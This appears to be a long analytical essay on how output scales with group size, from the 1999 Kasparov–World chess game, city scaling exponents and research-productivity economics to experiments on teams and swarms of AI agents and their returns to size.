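The 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and the World Team, which Yudkowsky used as evidence that human groups scale poorly, shows what a very large group needed to play well. Microsoft hosted the game and allowed a day for each move. Anyone could vote on the World Team's moves, and the team played the move with the most votes.

Unlike the jurors in Condorcet's model, members of the World Team shared their analysis before they voted. Four teenage players, all much weaker than Kasparov, published recommendations before each vote, and strong amateurs, chess clubs and people with chess programs posted their own analysis on a public forum. One of the four, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, worked closely with the forum. She and a few helpers collected the best suggestions into a growing tree of possible continuations, so that people could check and extend each other's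 work instead of repeating it. If the thousands of amateurs had simply voted for whatever looked best, they would probably have lost quickly, because most of them had far less than a 50% chance of finding the right move at Kasparov's level and they tended to fall for the same mistakes.

This turned the game into something closer to a disjunctive task. A good idea could come from anyone, and the organisers had to find it, test it and persuade the voters. On the tenth move, the World Team played a new idea of Krush's that led to a complicated, roughly balanced position. For about the next 40 moves, voters almost always followed Krush's recommendation. Kasparov later said no other game had taken as much effort.

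A small core of people who analysed positions seriously probably produced most of the World Team's advantage over its best individual members, so we can't estimate a returns exponent by comparing one player with five thousand voters. The team also had a day for each move, which gave it more time to combine its members' work than it would have had in an ordinary game.

The arrangement was also fragile. On move 51, the voters narrowly rejected Krush's recommendation, and one participant claimed to have cast many fraudulent votes. On move 58, Krush's analysis reached the website too late for the vote, and the World Team chose a move that gave Kasparov a straightforward win.

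## Do research fields, cities and economies scale better than teams?

Thousands of people on the World Team had to settle on a single move each turn. But two laboratories in the same research field can work for years without knowing about each other, and each can later use whatever the other publishes. If teams lose output mainly because their members have to coordinate, much larger populations might avoid most of the loss.

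### Cities

The best-known evidence for superlinear returns to population comes from cities. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) compared cities in the United States, China and Europe and found that many quantities grew as a power of population.

| Quantity | Exponent | Change per resident when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol stations (US) | 0.77 | −15% |
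| Road surface (Germany) | 0.83 | −11% |
| Homes (US) | 1.00 | none |
| Total wages (US) | 1.12 | +9% |
| Economic output (China) | 1.15 | +11% |
| Serious crimes (US) | 1.16 | +12% |
| New patents (US) | 1.27 | +21% |
| Private research jobs (US) | 1.34 | +27% |

Per person, larger cities need less infrastructure but produce more wealth and inventions. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the extra output to social interaction, and *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008) proposes a network model to explain it. In the simplest version, each person in a city twice as large has about 11% more useful contacts, and output rises with the number of contacts. Every link in a team takes up working time, whereas someone in a city of ten million ignores nearly everyone else and has a wider choice of people worth knowing than in a smaller city. Crime and new AIDS cases also rise faster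 than population, as we would expect if contact between people is the cause.

However, the exponent depends on where a city ends. For example, if a town of 100,000 produces one unit per person and a city of a million produces 1.41, the exponent is 1.15. Extending the city's boundary to include another million people in suburbs, who produce one unit each, lowers the exponent to 1.06. Bettencourt and colleagues used areas within which people commute to work, but said more detailed definitions would be desirable. In 2015, Elsa Arcaute and colleagues drew thousands of alternative maps of the cities of England and Wales, using different thresholds for population density and commuting. Most quantities grew roughly linearly with population on all of these maps, and where they didn't, the exponent varied considerably. An exponent of 1.15 is therefore not a general law of cities.

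Even if the exponents are right, they may not show that researchers become more productive in large cities. Private research jobs grew with population slightly faster than patents did, so patents per research job fell by about 5% with each doubling of population. Large cities seem to produce more patents per resident because a larger share of their residents do research. If those researchers moved there from smaller towns, the country might not have invented more. Comparing cities therefore can't show what would happen if the whole population doubled.

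### Population and technology over history

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) covers the whole world over a million years. Its argument relies on ideas being nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people or a billion will use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will improve its technology twice as fast. For most of history, better technology led to more people instead of richer people, because populations grew to the limit of their food supply. The population's growth rate should therefore have been proportional to its size.

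This fits the rough estimates we have. World population grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, by 0.07% a year from then until 1600, and by 2% a year in the 1960s. Growth has slowed since then. In Kremer's model, this happens because families have fewer children as they become richer.

Another test comes from around 10,000 BC, when the ice sheets melted and rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. The regions presumably began with similar technology, but the larger ones had more people.

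| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

By 1500, the regions' levels of technology were in the same order as their land areas. Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that chance would produce this order only one time in 120. But five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. When Kremer fitted the model to the Old World, it predicted only about a sixth of the estimated population density of the Americas. Larger populations probably did advance faster, but this evidence isn't enough to determine an exponent.

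### Two brakes on research

Economists usually describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it in this form:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, *I* is the amount of research at a given time, often measured by the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The other two symbols represent different factors that slow progress.

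The parallelisation exponent, λ, measures how much people gain by doing research at the same time. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* why λ may be below 1. A second identical factory doubles production, but a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If λ is 0.5 and we ignore the other brake, ten researchers working for one year achieve about as much as one researcher working for 3.2 years.

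The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate the same researchers can sustain. Spreading the work over a longer period avoids the first brake but not this one, because the easy discoveries still run out.

Growth stays steady only if the number of researchers rises fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty. Technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If λ/β is one third and research effort grows by 4.5% a year, technology grows by 1.5% a year.

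### Falling research productivity

The rising difficulty shows up in many fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort, which it measures as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, US research effort has risen 23-fold, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

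| Field | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Deaths from heart disease, 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% |
| Sales of US companies, over three decades | −11.1% |

The ranges come from different measures of research. Cotton is the one case in which research productivity may have risen.

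These figures can be misleading, as with computer chips. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and keeping that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. But a doubling added only a few thousand transistors in 1971, compared with billions in 2014. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, so a team that adds the same number of transistors every year counts as less and less productive. They admit that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

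Over the same 43 years, research effort doubled about four times and chip density doubled more than 21 times. Density therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort (β = 0.2, the lowest value Bloom and colleagues report), while productivity in the whole economy rose by only about a third of a doubling (β = 3.4). Research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies expanded their research so fast, not because ideas ran out especially quickly. Chip makers may also have benefited from discoveries in other fields, in which case their own research achieved less than these figures suggest.

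### How well does research parallelise?

A 41-fold fall in research productivity doesn't necessarily mean that ideas have become 41 times harder to find. Growth fell by a factor of only about 1.8, and the rest of the decline comes from the 23-fold rise in effort. Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1, which means 23 times the effort should have produced 23 times the growth. If λ is lower, the extra researchers would have added less even if ideas had not become harder to find.

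| Assumed λ | Speed-up expected from 23 times the effort | Implied rise in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 times | 41 times |
| 0.75 | 10.5 times | 19 times |
| 0.5 | 4.8 times | 9 times |
| 0.2 | 1.9 times | 3 times |

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes an even more extreme view, in which both exponents are close to zero. Ideas then don't get harder to find, but adding researchers barely speeds up progress. All of these assumptions fit the past about equally well, because research effort rose gradually alongside technology. But the assumptions imply very different outcomes if the number of researchers suddenly jumps, which is why λ matters so much for forecasts of AI research.

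Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate both exponents from US data for 1948 to 2014. The best fit for λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so almost any plausible value is consistent with the data. The level of technology and the amount of research rose together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data gave only about as much information as three independent observations. The ratio λ/β was much easier to estimate, at about 0.25, provided that λ is above zero. But the data were only weak evidence that this measure of research affects productivity at all, and Erdil and colleagues think it may be the wrong measure.

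Other researchers have measured output by patents. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) collected several such estimates, most of them well below 0.5. Some forecasters assume a value instead, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75.

| Basis of the figure | λ |
|---|---|
| US productivity and research spending (Erdil and colleagues) | 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82 |
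| World population history and modern growth (Kremer) | 1.2 |
| Simplifying assumption (Bloom and colleagues) | 1 |
| Assumption for the whole economy (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | 0.75 |
| Patents in different countries (Porter and Stern, in Besiroglu and colleagues) | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| US patents over time (Abdih and Joutz, in Besiroglu and colleagues) | 0.21 |
| Patents and research spending (Kortum, in Besiroglu and colleagues) | 0.12 to 0.30 |

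The published estimates of the exponent average only about 0.2. If that is right, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 15%, compared with 68% if the exponent were 0.75.

The low estimates could be too low. Errors in measuring research usually push this kind of estimate towards zero, and patents vary enormously in value. Kremer's 1.2 isn't comparable, because Kremer counts everyone alive as a potential inventor. The figure follows from the observations that population growth was once proportional to population and that modern productivity grows about twice as fast as population. But the number of researchers has grown several times faster than the population, so much of the progress Kremer attributes to a larger population came from a larger share of people doing research.

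λ can also differ between kinds of expansion. Bloom and colleagues point out that duplication should be worse when research doubles in one year than when it grows gradually and people have time to find new directions. New researchers may also be less talented than existing ones. Weighting researchers by their wages partly corrects for this, but Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that a fuller correction would raise λ/β for the economy from about a third to three fifths.

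Trammell goes further and doubts that any constant exponent can hold without limit. If one did, enough researchers could make progress at any speed, even with a λ of 0.2. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, build and test the improvements in sequence. Better tools, such as an accurate simulation of the factory, could raise this limit, but Trammell says that how fast such tools improve has barely been studied.

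### Large and small science teams

Bloom and colleagues also cite evidence from the economist Benjamin Jones that research teams have grown and that inventors are older when they first receive a patent. Jones argues that people now have to learn more before they can add anything new, so they specialise and then need one another's knowledge. On this account, teams are partly a response to ideas becoming harder to find.

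In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi analysed about 20 million papers and 2 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. By 2000, papers with several authors received about twice as many citations as single-author papers. Teams therefore had a clear advantage per paper but not per author, since they averaged more than three members. It's hard to calculate a returns exponent from these figures because scientists divide their time among several papers.

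Large and small teams also seem to produce different kinds of work. In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They called a paper disruptive if later papers cited it without citing the work it had built on. Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. However, a paper with a long reference list tends to look less disruptive on this measure, because the papers that cite it are more likely to also cite something on its list. Teams of different sizes also choose different problems, and three people could not have built the detectors that first observed gravitational waves.

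These results suggest that a field with many small teams could explore more directions than a field of the same size with a few large teams. But small teams that don't talk to each other may repeat one another's work, so dividing a field into small teams can reduce the effort spent on coordination while increasing duplication.

### More people can share each idea

A society can gain from its size even if each added researcher contributes less than the last. Suppose λ is 0.5 and two isolated societies start with the same technology and the same share of people doing research, but one has four times the population. Together, the larger society's researchers make discoveries only twice as fast as the smaller society's, so each one is half as productive. But everyone in the larger society can use all the discoveries, so living standards there rise twice as fast.

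This faster growth doesn't last, because the larger society also reaches the harder ideas sooner. If both populations later grow at the same rate, the equation implies that technology will eventually grow at the same rate in both, but its level will stay higher in the larger society by a factor of 4^(λ/β). With Bloom and colleagues' ratio of about a third, that factor is 1.6. Four times as many people, each 1.6 times as productive, produce 6.3 times as much. Total output therefore scales superlinearly, as population to the power 1.33, while technology scales only as population to the power 0.33.

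## How does the performance of AI agent teams change with their size?

Copies of one AI model start with the same knowledge, need no training and can read each other's work in seconds, so a team of them might avoid some of the losses that hold back human groups. But the task itself imposes one limit on every team, human or AI.

### Amdahl's law

Some parts of a job have to happen in order. Nobody can test a program before someone has written it, however many testers are waiting. In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out what this means for machines with many processors. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel and the rest cannot, *s* workers finish faster than one worker by a factor of

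1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Adding agents shortens only the part of a task that they can do in parallel. If 5% of a task is sequential, 100 agents finish about 17 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish more than 20 times as fast.

| Agents | Speed-up if 1% is sequential | If 5% | If 10% | If 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
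| No limit | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |

In the 5% column, the returns exponent is about 0.84 for the first tenfold increase in agents, 0.39 for the second and 0.07 for the third. An exponent measured on small teams can therefore greatly overstate what a large team would gain, even without coordination overhead.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. Suppose a job has one hour of sequential work and 19 hours of parallel work. One agent would take 20 hours to finish it, and 100 agents would take about 1.2. But if the 100 agents spent the full 20 hours on a bigger job with the same one-hour sequential part, they would complete 1,901 hours of work, about 95 times as much as one agent. Gustafson's law describes this second case, and it suits tasks such as searching millions of files for security faults, where there is always more to search, while Amdahl's law suits projects with a fixed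 end.

### Sharing a coding job

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to complete 20 small programming tasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on one another. Under the law, five agents could be at most 3.6 times as fast as one on the most parallel version, 1.7 times on a mixed version and 1.2 times on the most sequential version.

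When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the speed-ups followed that order. Teams working on the most parallel version typically finished 2.19 times as fast as one agent. This was below the law's limit, mainly because of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short of the limit.

In a second experiment, the agents divided the work among themselves. The median speed-up across all runs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a self-organised team was usually slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work and started tasks before the code they needed existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Larger teams also sent more messages, as Brooks would have expected. But agents in self-organised teams spent less time waiting, because a fast agent could take over work from a slow one.

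Even with tasks assigned in advance, teams working on the most sequential version used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average, and were only 1.13 times as fast.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports a similar loss in quality, with the best coding agents losing nearly half their capability when two of them shared a job. When each agent has only half the information, the two can easily write code that doesn't fit together, and neither may detect the mismatch.

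### When does a team do better work?

In a much broader comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same prompts, tools and total compute for single agents and teams. In some teams, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results. Other teams had a lead agent that assigned and checked the work, agents that talked directly to one another, or both.

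| Task | Team structure | Change in score compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Lead agent | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Direct conversation | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four structures | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes, so if one agent scored 30% alone, a team would score about 54% with the largest gain and 9% with the largest loss. A financial question often splits into parts that agents can research separately. In the planning task, each step limits what can come next, so dividing the reasoning among agents lowered performance. Teams also struggled when a task required many different tools, because each agent had only part of the budget and needed much of that share to use the tools.

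Mistakes spread further when no agent checked them. By the study's measure, teams of separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a lead agent. Voting can cancel out errors on a question with one short answer, but in a long task an early mistake affects everything that follows.

Because the budget was fixed, this study is a fair test of how to organise a given amount of compute. It tests the effect of adding agents less directly, because adding an agent normally adds compute too. In this study, each member of a team of four had only about a quarter of the budget. Some of the teams that lost to a single agent might have won if each member had had as much compute as that agent.

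The study also found that once a single agent got more than about 45% of a benchmark right, a team tended to do worse. The newest version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reports that in 94% of further tests on two benchmarks of computer work, this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule, not a universal principle. Their full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, although it picked the best structure in 87% of new cases.

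Teams can remain useful as models improve, despite saturation. A better agent leaves fewer mistakes for other agents to fix, while coordinating takes about as much work as before, so a team helps less on any given task. But people with a better model also attempt harder tasks, and on those a single agent may again score well below 45%.

### Do agents that talk to each other think alike?

Agents don't have to divide a job. They can all answer the same question and pool their answers, as a jury does. If their answers have a correlation of ρ, the effective team size is again N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), as with human voters. Bertalanič and Fortuna extend this formula by letting the correlation change with team size:

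ρ = c × N^(−β)

The number *c* sets how alike the answers are, and β sets how quickly they become less alike as the team grows. In a large team, (N − 1)ρ is about c × N^(1 − β), which leads to three cases:

- If β is 0, the correlation never falls, and the effective size cannot exceed 1/c.
- If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, roughly as N^β / c. The returns exponent is then β.
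- If β is 1 or more, the correlation falls so fast that the effective size grows in proportion to the team.

The three cases hardly differ in a team of two or three, but they differ greatly in a large one. The table uses *c* = 0.4.

| Agents | Effective size at β = 0 | At β = 0.25 | At β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 25 | 7,143 |

To find out which case applies, Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each agent answered a question alone and then revised its answer twice after reading everyone else's. On all three sets of questions, β was about 0. The ceiling was only 1.2 effective agents on the two multiple-choice sets and 1.8 on the arithmetic set. When agents revised their arithmetic without seeing the others' answers, β rose to about 0.25, and 30 agents were equivalent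 to about six effective agents.

A simple model of conformity explains the ceiling. Suppose an agent who disagrees with the majority has a 10% chance of giving in each time it reads a majority answer. After ten such answers, only about 35% of the dissenting agents still disagree, whether the team has 20 members or 2,000. Reading ten answers in one round has nearly the same effect as reading five in each of two rounds.

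The debates raised accuracy, but most of the benefit seems to come from a second look at the question, which a single agent can take alone. In one control, agents saw their own earlier answer presented as if a colleague had written it. In another, they read answers to unrelated questions. Seeing their own answer again raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and real debate differed from this by at most three points.

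Mixing models from three different companies made the answers less alike and raised the limit on team performance, but changing how often agents communicated, or with how many other agents, did not.

These ceilings might be higher for today's leading systems, because most of the models tested had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and a stronger model may be less likely to switch to a wrong majority answer. Effective size also measures the variety of answers, so 30 agents that all reach the right answer have an effective size of 1. Because the agents all worked on the same question, the result has little bearing on teams that split a job into parts.

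### Is there a best team size?

If extra agents add less and less new information but keep lengthening the conversation, performance should eventually fall. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, using teams of one to eight agents in which every agent in a team used the same model. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation, and the first agent then wrote the final answer. Teams built from small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did worse than one agent. Teams built from models about ten times as large improved at first as agents were added, then declined.

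Longer conversations might have confused the agents because there was more to read. To rule this out, the researchers added filler text so that every team read the same amount. With Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. But each subject had only 17 questions, which the researchers ran three times, so the fall between four agents and eight was four answers out of 51. This kind of meeting plausibly works best with about four participants, but the evidence is weak.

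The increase in token use is clearer. Each added agent writes contributions that all the others have to read, so the number of tokens grew with the square of the team's size. Brooks's communication links grow at the same rate. Agents read much faster than people, but that doesn't change the growth rate.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of up to 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library system. The total number of tokens used for the same application was lowest with a single agent and rose with every increase in team size. Tokens per agent were lowest with around eight agents, but this doesn't show that eight is the best team size, since tokens per agent can fall just because more agents share the work. Finding the best size would require comparing the application's quality, or the time it took to build,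 with the total number of tokens used.

Most studies compare one model with a group of a single fixed size, as Flint et al. (2026) point out in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Results at two group sizes are not enough to show the shape of a curve, which is why there are so few returns exponents for agents compared with training compute.

### Do newer models work together better?

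Some of these failures look like problems that better models could overcome. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* compared several generations of Claude by giving swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the swarm grew. Eighty copies of Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes, most of which were never added, often because they conflicted with another agent's changes.

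Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5, the most recent model tested, was the only one whose agents often worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes. That is progress in coordination, but all the games were bad, whichever model built them and whether or not the agents had a designated chief executive.

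Copies also tend to make the same choices at the same time. In one early run, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their copy of the project the same name. When Anthropic asked another swarm to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. The correlation problem therefore also occurs in models far larger than Qwen2.5-7B.

A different experiment measured how much worse a group decides when its members hold different facts. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, which together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups did worse, choosing correctly about 85% of the time with Mythos 5, the strongest model, and only 17% to 36% of the time with the other models.

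Greater general ability may not be enough to make agents cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight widely used models that were told to help their teammates and could do so without any loss to themselves. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative. Developers may have to train for teamwork specifically, as they have done for coding and mathematics.

Mollick (2026), who studies management, is more optimistic in *The Dot and the Swarm*. He had expected that people would have to design teams of agents carefully, much as they design companies, but by October 2026 he had concluded that organising work was just another skill that models could learn. The improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 fits this view. So do the systems OpenAI and Anthropic now sell in which a lead agent creates its own team.

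### Swarms that search

Swarms do better when their members can search in different places. In the same report, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them look for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. For comparison, it had separate agents search particular parts of the code without communicating. With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

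The swarm found about three times as many vulnerabilities per token as the separate agents. But roughly half of its discoveries were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both groups searched, they did about equally well per token, so the swarm's advantage came largely from being free to decide where to look. The swarm's agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both groups.

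The swarm kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so returns to extra tokens were close to linear over the run, as we would expect from Gustafson's law when there is plenty left to find. The experiment doesn't show whether 90 agents would have found twice as many as 45, because Anthropic didn't vary the size of the swarm.

### Better organisation

On problems with a single answer, good organisation can keep agents from all pursuing the same idea. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) used ideas from research on human organisations to design a system for research-level mathematics. They tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in the ArXivMath benchmark.

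| Organisation | Share solved | Problems solved out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% | 8 |
| Team of four | 57% | 13 |
| Phased organisation | 78% | 18 |

Lattimer and colleagues found that a simple team tends to settle early on one line of reasoning and stay there. They call this an idea basin. The phased organisation first explores alternatives, in effect keeping agents apart while they need different ideas, and then has a team check each promising answer for mistakes. This fits the evidence on debate, where agents who read each other's answers too early lost most of their variety.

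The gain from 8 problems to 18 is large, though 23 problems is a small sample. The gain depends on organisation as well as team size, and the compute each arrangement used also affects how much of it can be credited to organisation alone. On another benchmark, the researchers ran the same ten agents either as one group or as several separate teams. The better structure scored up to 13 points higher, but which structure was better depended on the task. An analyst who plotted performance against team size without considering structure could easily find a rising curve, a falling one or no pattern.

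### Is a team worth the cost?

A user can use extra compute to run a team of agents or to let one agent think for longer. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared these options on 50 web applications that agents had to build from a description. In each team, a lead agent could give parts of the work to up to five others at once. The score was the share of automated tests that the finished applications passed.

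| Model and reasoning effort | Score alone | Score as a team | Cost per app alone | Cost as a team | Minutes alone | Minutes as a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 75 | 174 |

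Using a team multiplied the cost by between 1.8 and 5.1, depending on the model and effort level. Of the four differences in score, only GPT-6 Sol's gain at medium effort was statistically significant. A single GPT-6 Sol at maximum effort scored higher than the medium-effort team, but it cost 1.6 times as much and took about three times as long. So for this model, a team was a reasonable choice when speed mattered.

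Teams were not reliably faster, though. The best speed-up was about 1.4, which Amdahl's law predicts for five agents if only about a third of the work can run in parallel. Claude's teams were slower than a single Claude because the lead usually wrote a detailed plan first and then sent out builders and testers in successive groups. Most of the extra cost came from agents rereading the description and their own earlier work each time they called the model.

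These results fit the saturation effect. Three of the four single agents already scored about 90%, which left little for a team to improve, and the lowest-scoring agent gained the most. A harder benchmark might therefore show larger gains. Vals AI ran each set-up only once.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest swarm with a published result worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without bound in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can, resolving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof passed a formal check in Lean.

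OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, using an internal model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The effort on this problem took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

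The agents seem to have worked mostly separately. They sent only about one message for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, whereas in a debate everyone reads everyone else's answer. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later, it used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others. Like the phased organisation, this delayed the exchange of ideas until the groups had developed their own.

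The problem was also well suited to a swarm because Lean could reject a false proof at the end, though the agents couldn't use it to identify promising ideas.

This success shows that 10,000 agents can work productively on one problem, but we can't estimate a returns exponent from it because nobody ran the same problem with 100 or 1,000 agents. A smaller group might have found the proof in the same time, taken a week, or failed to find it. OpenAI also replaced the model with an improved version partway through and gave the agents a result from an easier problem to build on.

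That easier problem concerned the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. Navier–Stokes took up to about 180 times as many agent-hours. But we don't know how much harder it was, and the larger group started with the smaller group's answer, so we can't use the two results to measure how performance changes with team size. The Euler result does suggest that a team of that size was already enough for a major result.

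### Do more agents add speed or intelligence?

In October 2026, a month after the proof, Naam wrote in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that he doubted running many agents in parallel would make AI dramatically more capable. He thought it would add speed more than intelligence. Copies of a model can divide up a job and finish sooner, but they all have the same knowledge and blind spots. If one copy can't understand a problem, a million copies may not either.

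By contrast, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents that can together do more than any one model, much as human intelligence grew through social life.

Several experiments support Naam, because in each of them more agents added little understanding that a single agent lacked. Small models gained almost as much from rereading their own answers as from debating with others. Groups whose members each had only some of the facts made worse choices than one agent with all of them. When Vals AI gave agents teams to work with, three of the four differences in quality were too small to distinguish from chance.

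But parallel agents aren't always faster, either. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, self-organised teams were usually slower than one agent, and teams of Claude agents took up to 2.3 times as long as a single Claude. Speed depends on how much of the task is sequential and how well the team divides the rest.

Some teams also did better work, not just faster. In Kim and colleagues' study, teams with a lead agent scored 80.8% higher on financial analysis with the same total compute. Lattimer and colleagues' organisation solved ten problems that the independent agents, using the same model, did not solve overall. Teams may do better because each agent can concentrate on one part of a problem without filling its working memory with the rest. An agent may also be more likely to find fault with an argument it didn't write. The individual agents don't become more intelligent, but the system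 can do more, just as a company can design an aircraft that none of its employees could design alone.

Speed also becomes harder to distinguish from intelligence on very long problems. A single agent writing at the average rate of the agents in OpenAI's swarm would have needed about 100 years to produce the swarm's 130 billion tokens. It might have found a shorter route, since many of those tokens went into approaches that failed. Even so, a system that does decades of search in four days can solve problems that one instance could not solve in any useful time, and that advantage would matter to a rival even if it came only from speed.

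Naam's argument is therefore strongest for copies that all answer the same question, and for work in which every step depends on the last. It is weakest for problems that agents can divide or approach in different ways, especially if a computer can check the results. There is still very little evidence either way about large swarms doing work that nobody can check quickly, such as choosing a business strategy. A useful experiment would give the same hard problems to teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, once with the same total compute for every team and once with the same compute for every agent. The first comparison would measure the effect of team size alone, and the second would measure the combined effect of more agents and more compute.

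## Can one AI system outperform a large human organisation?

Genewein and colleagues informally define a superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The system would also have to finish in a tenth of the time or less, and meet both standards on virtually every kind of task people care about. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but doesn't qualify because it does only one thing.

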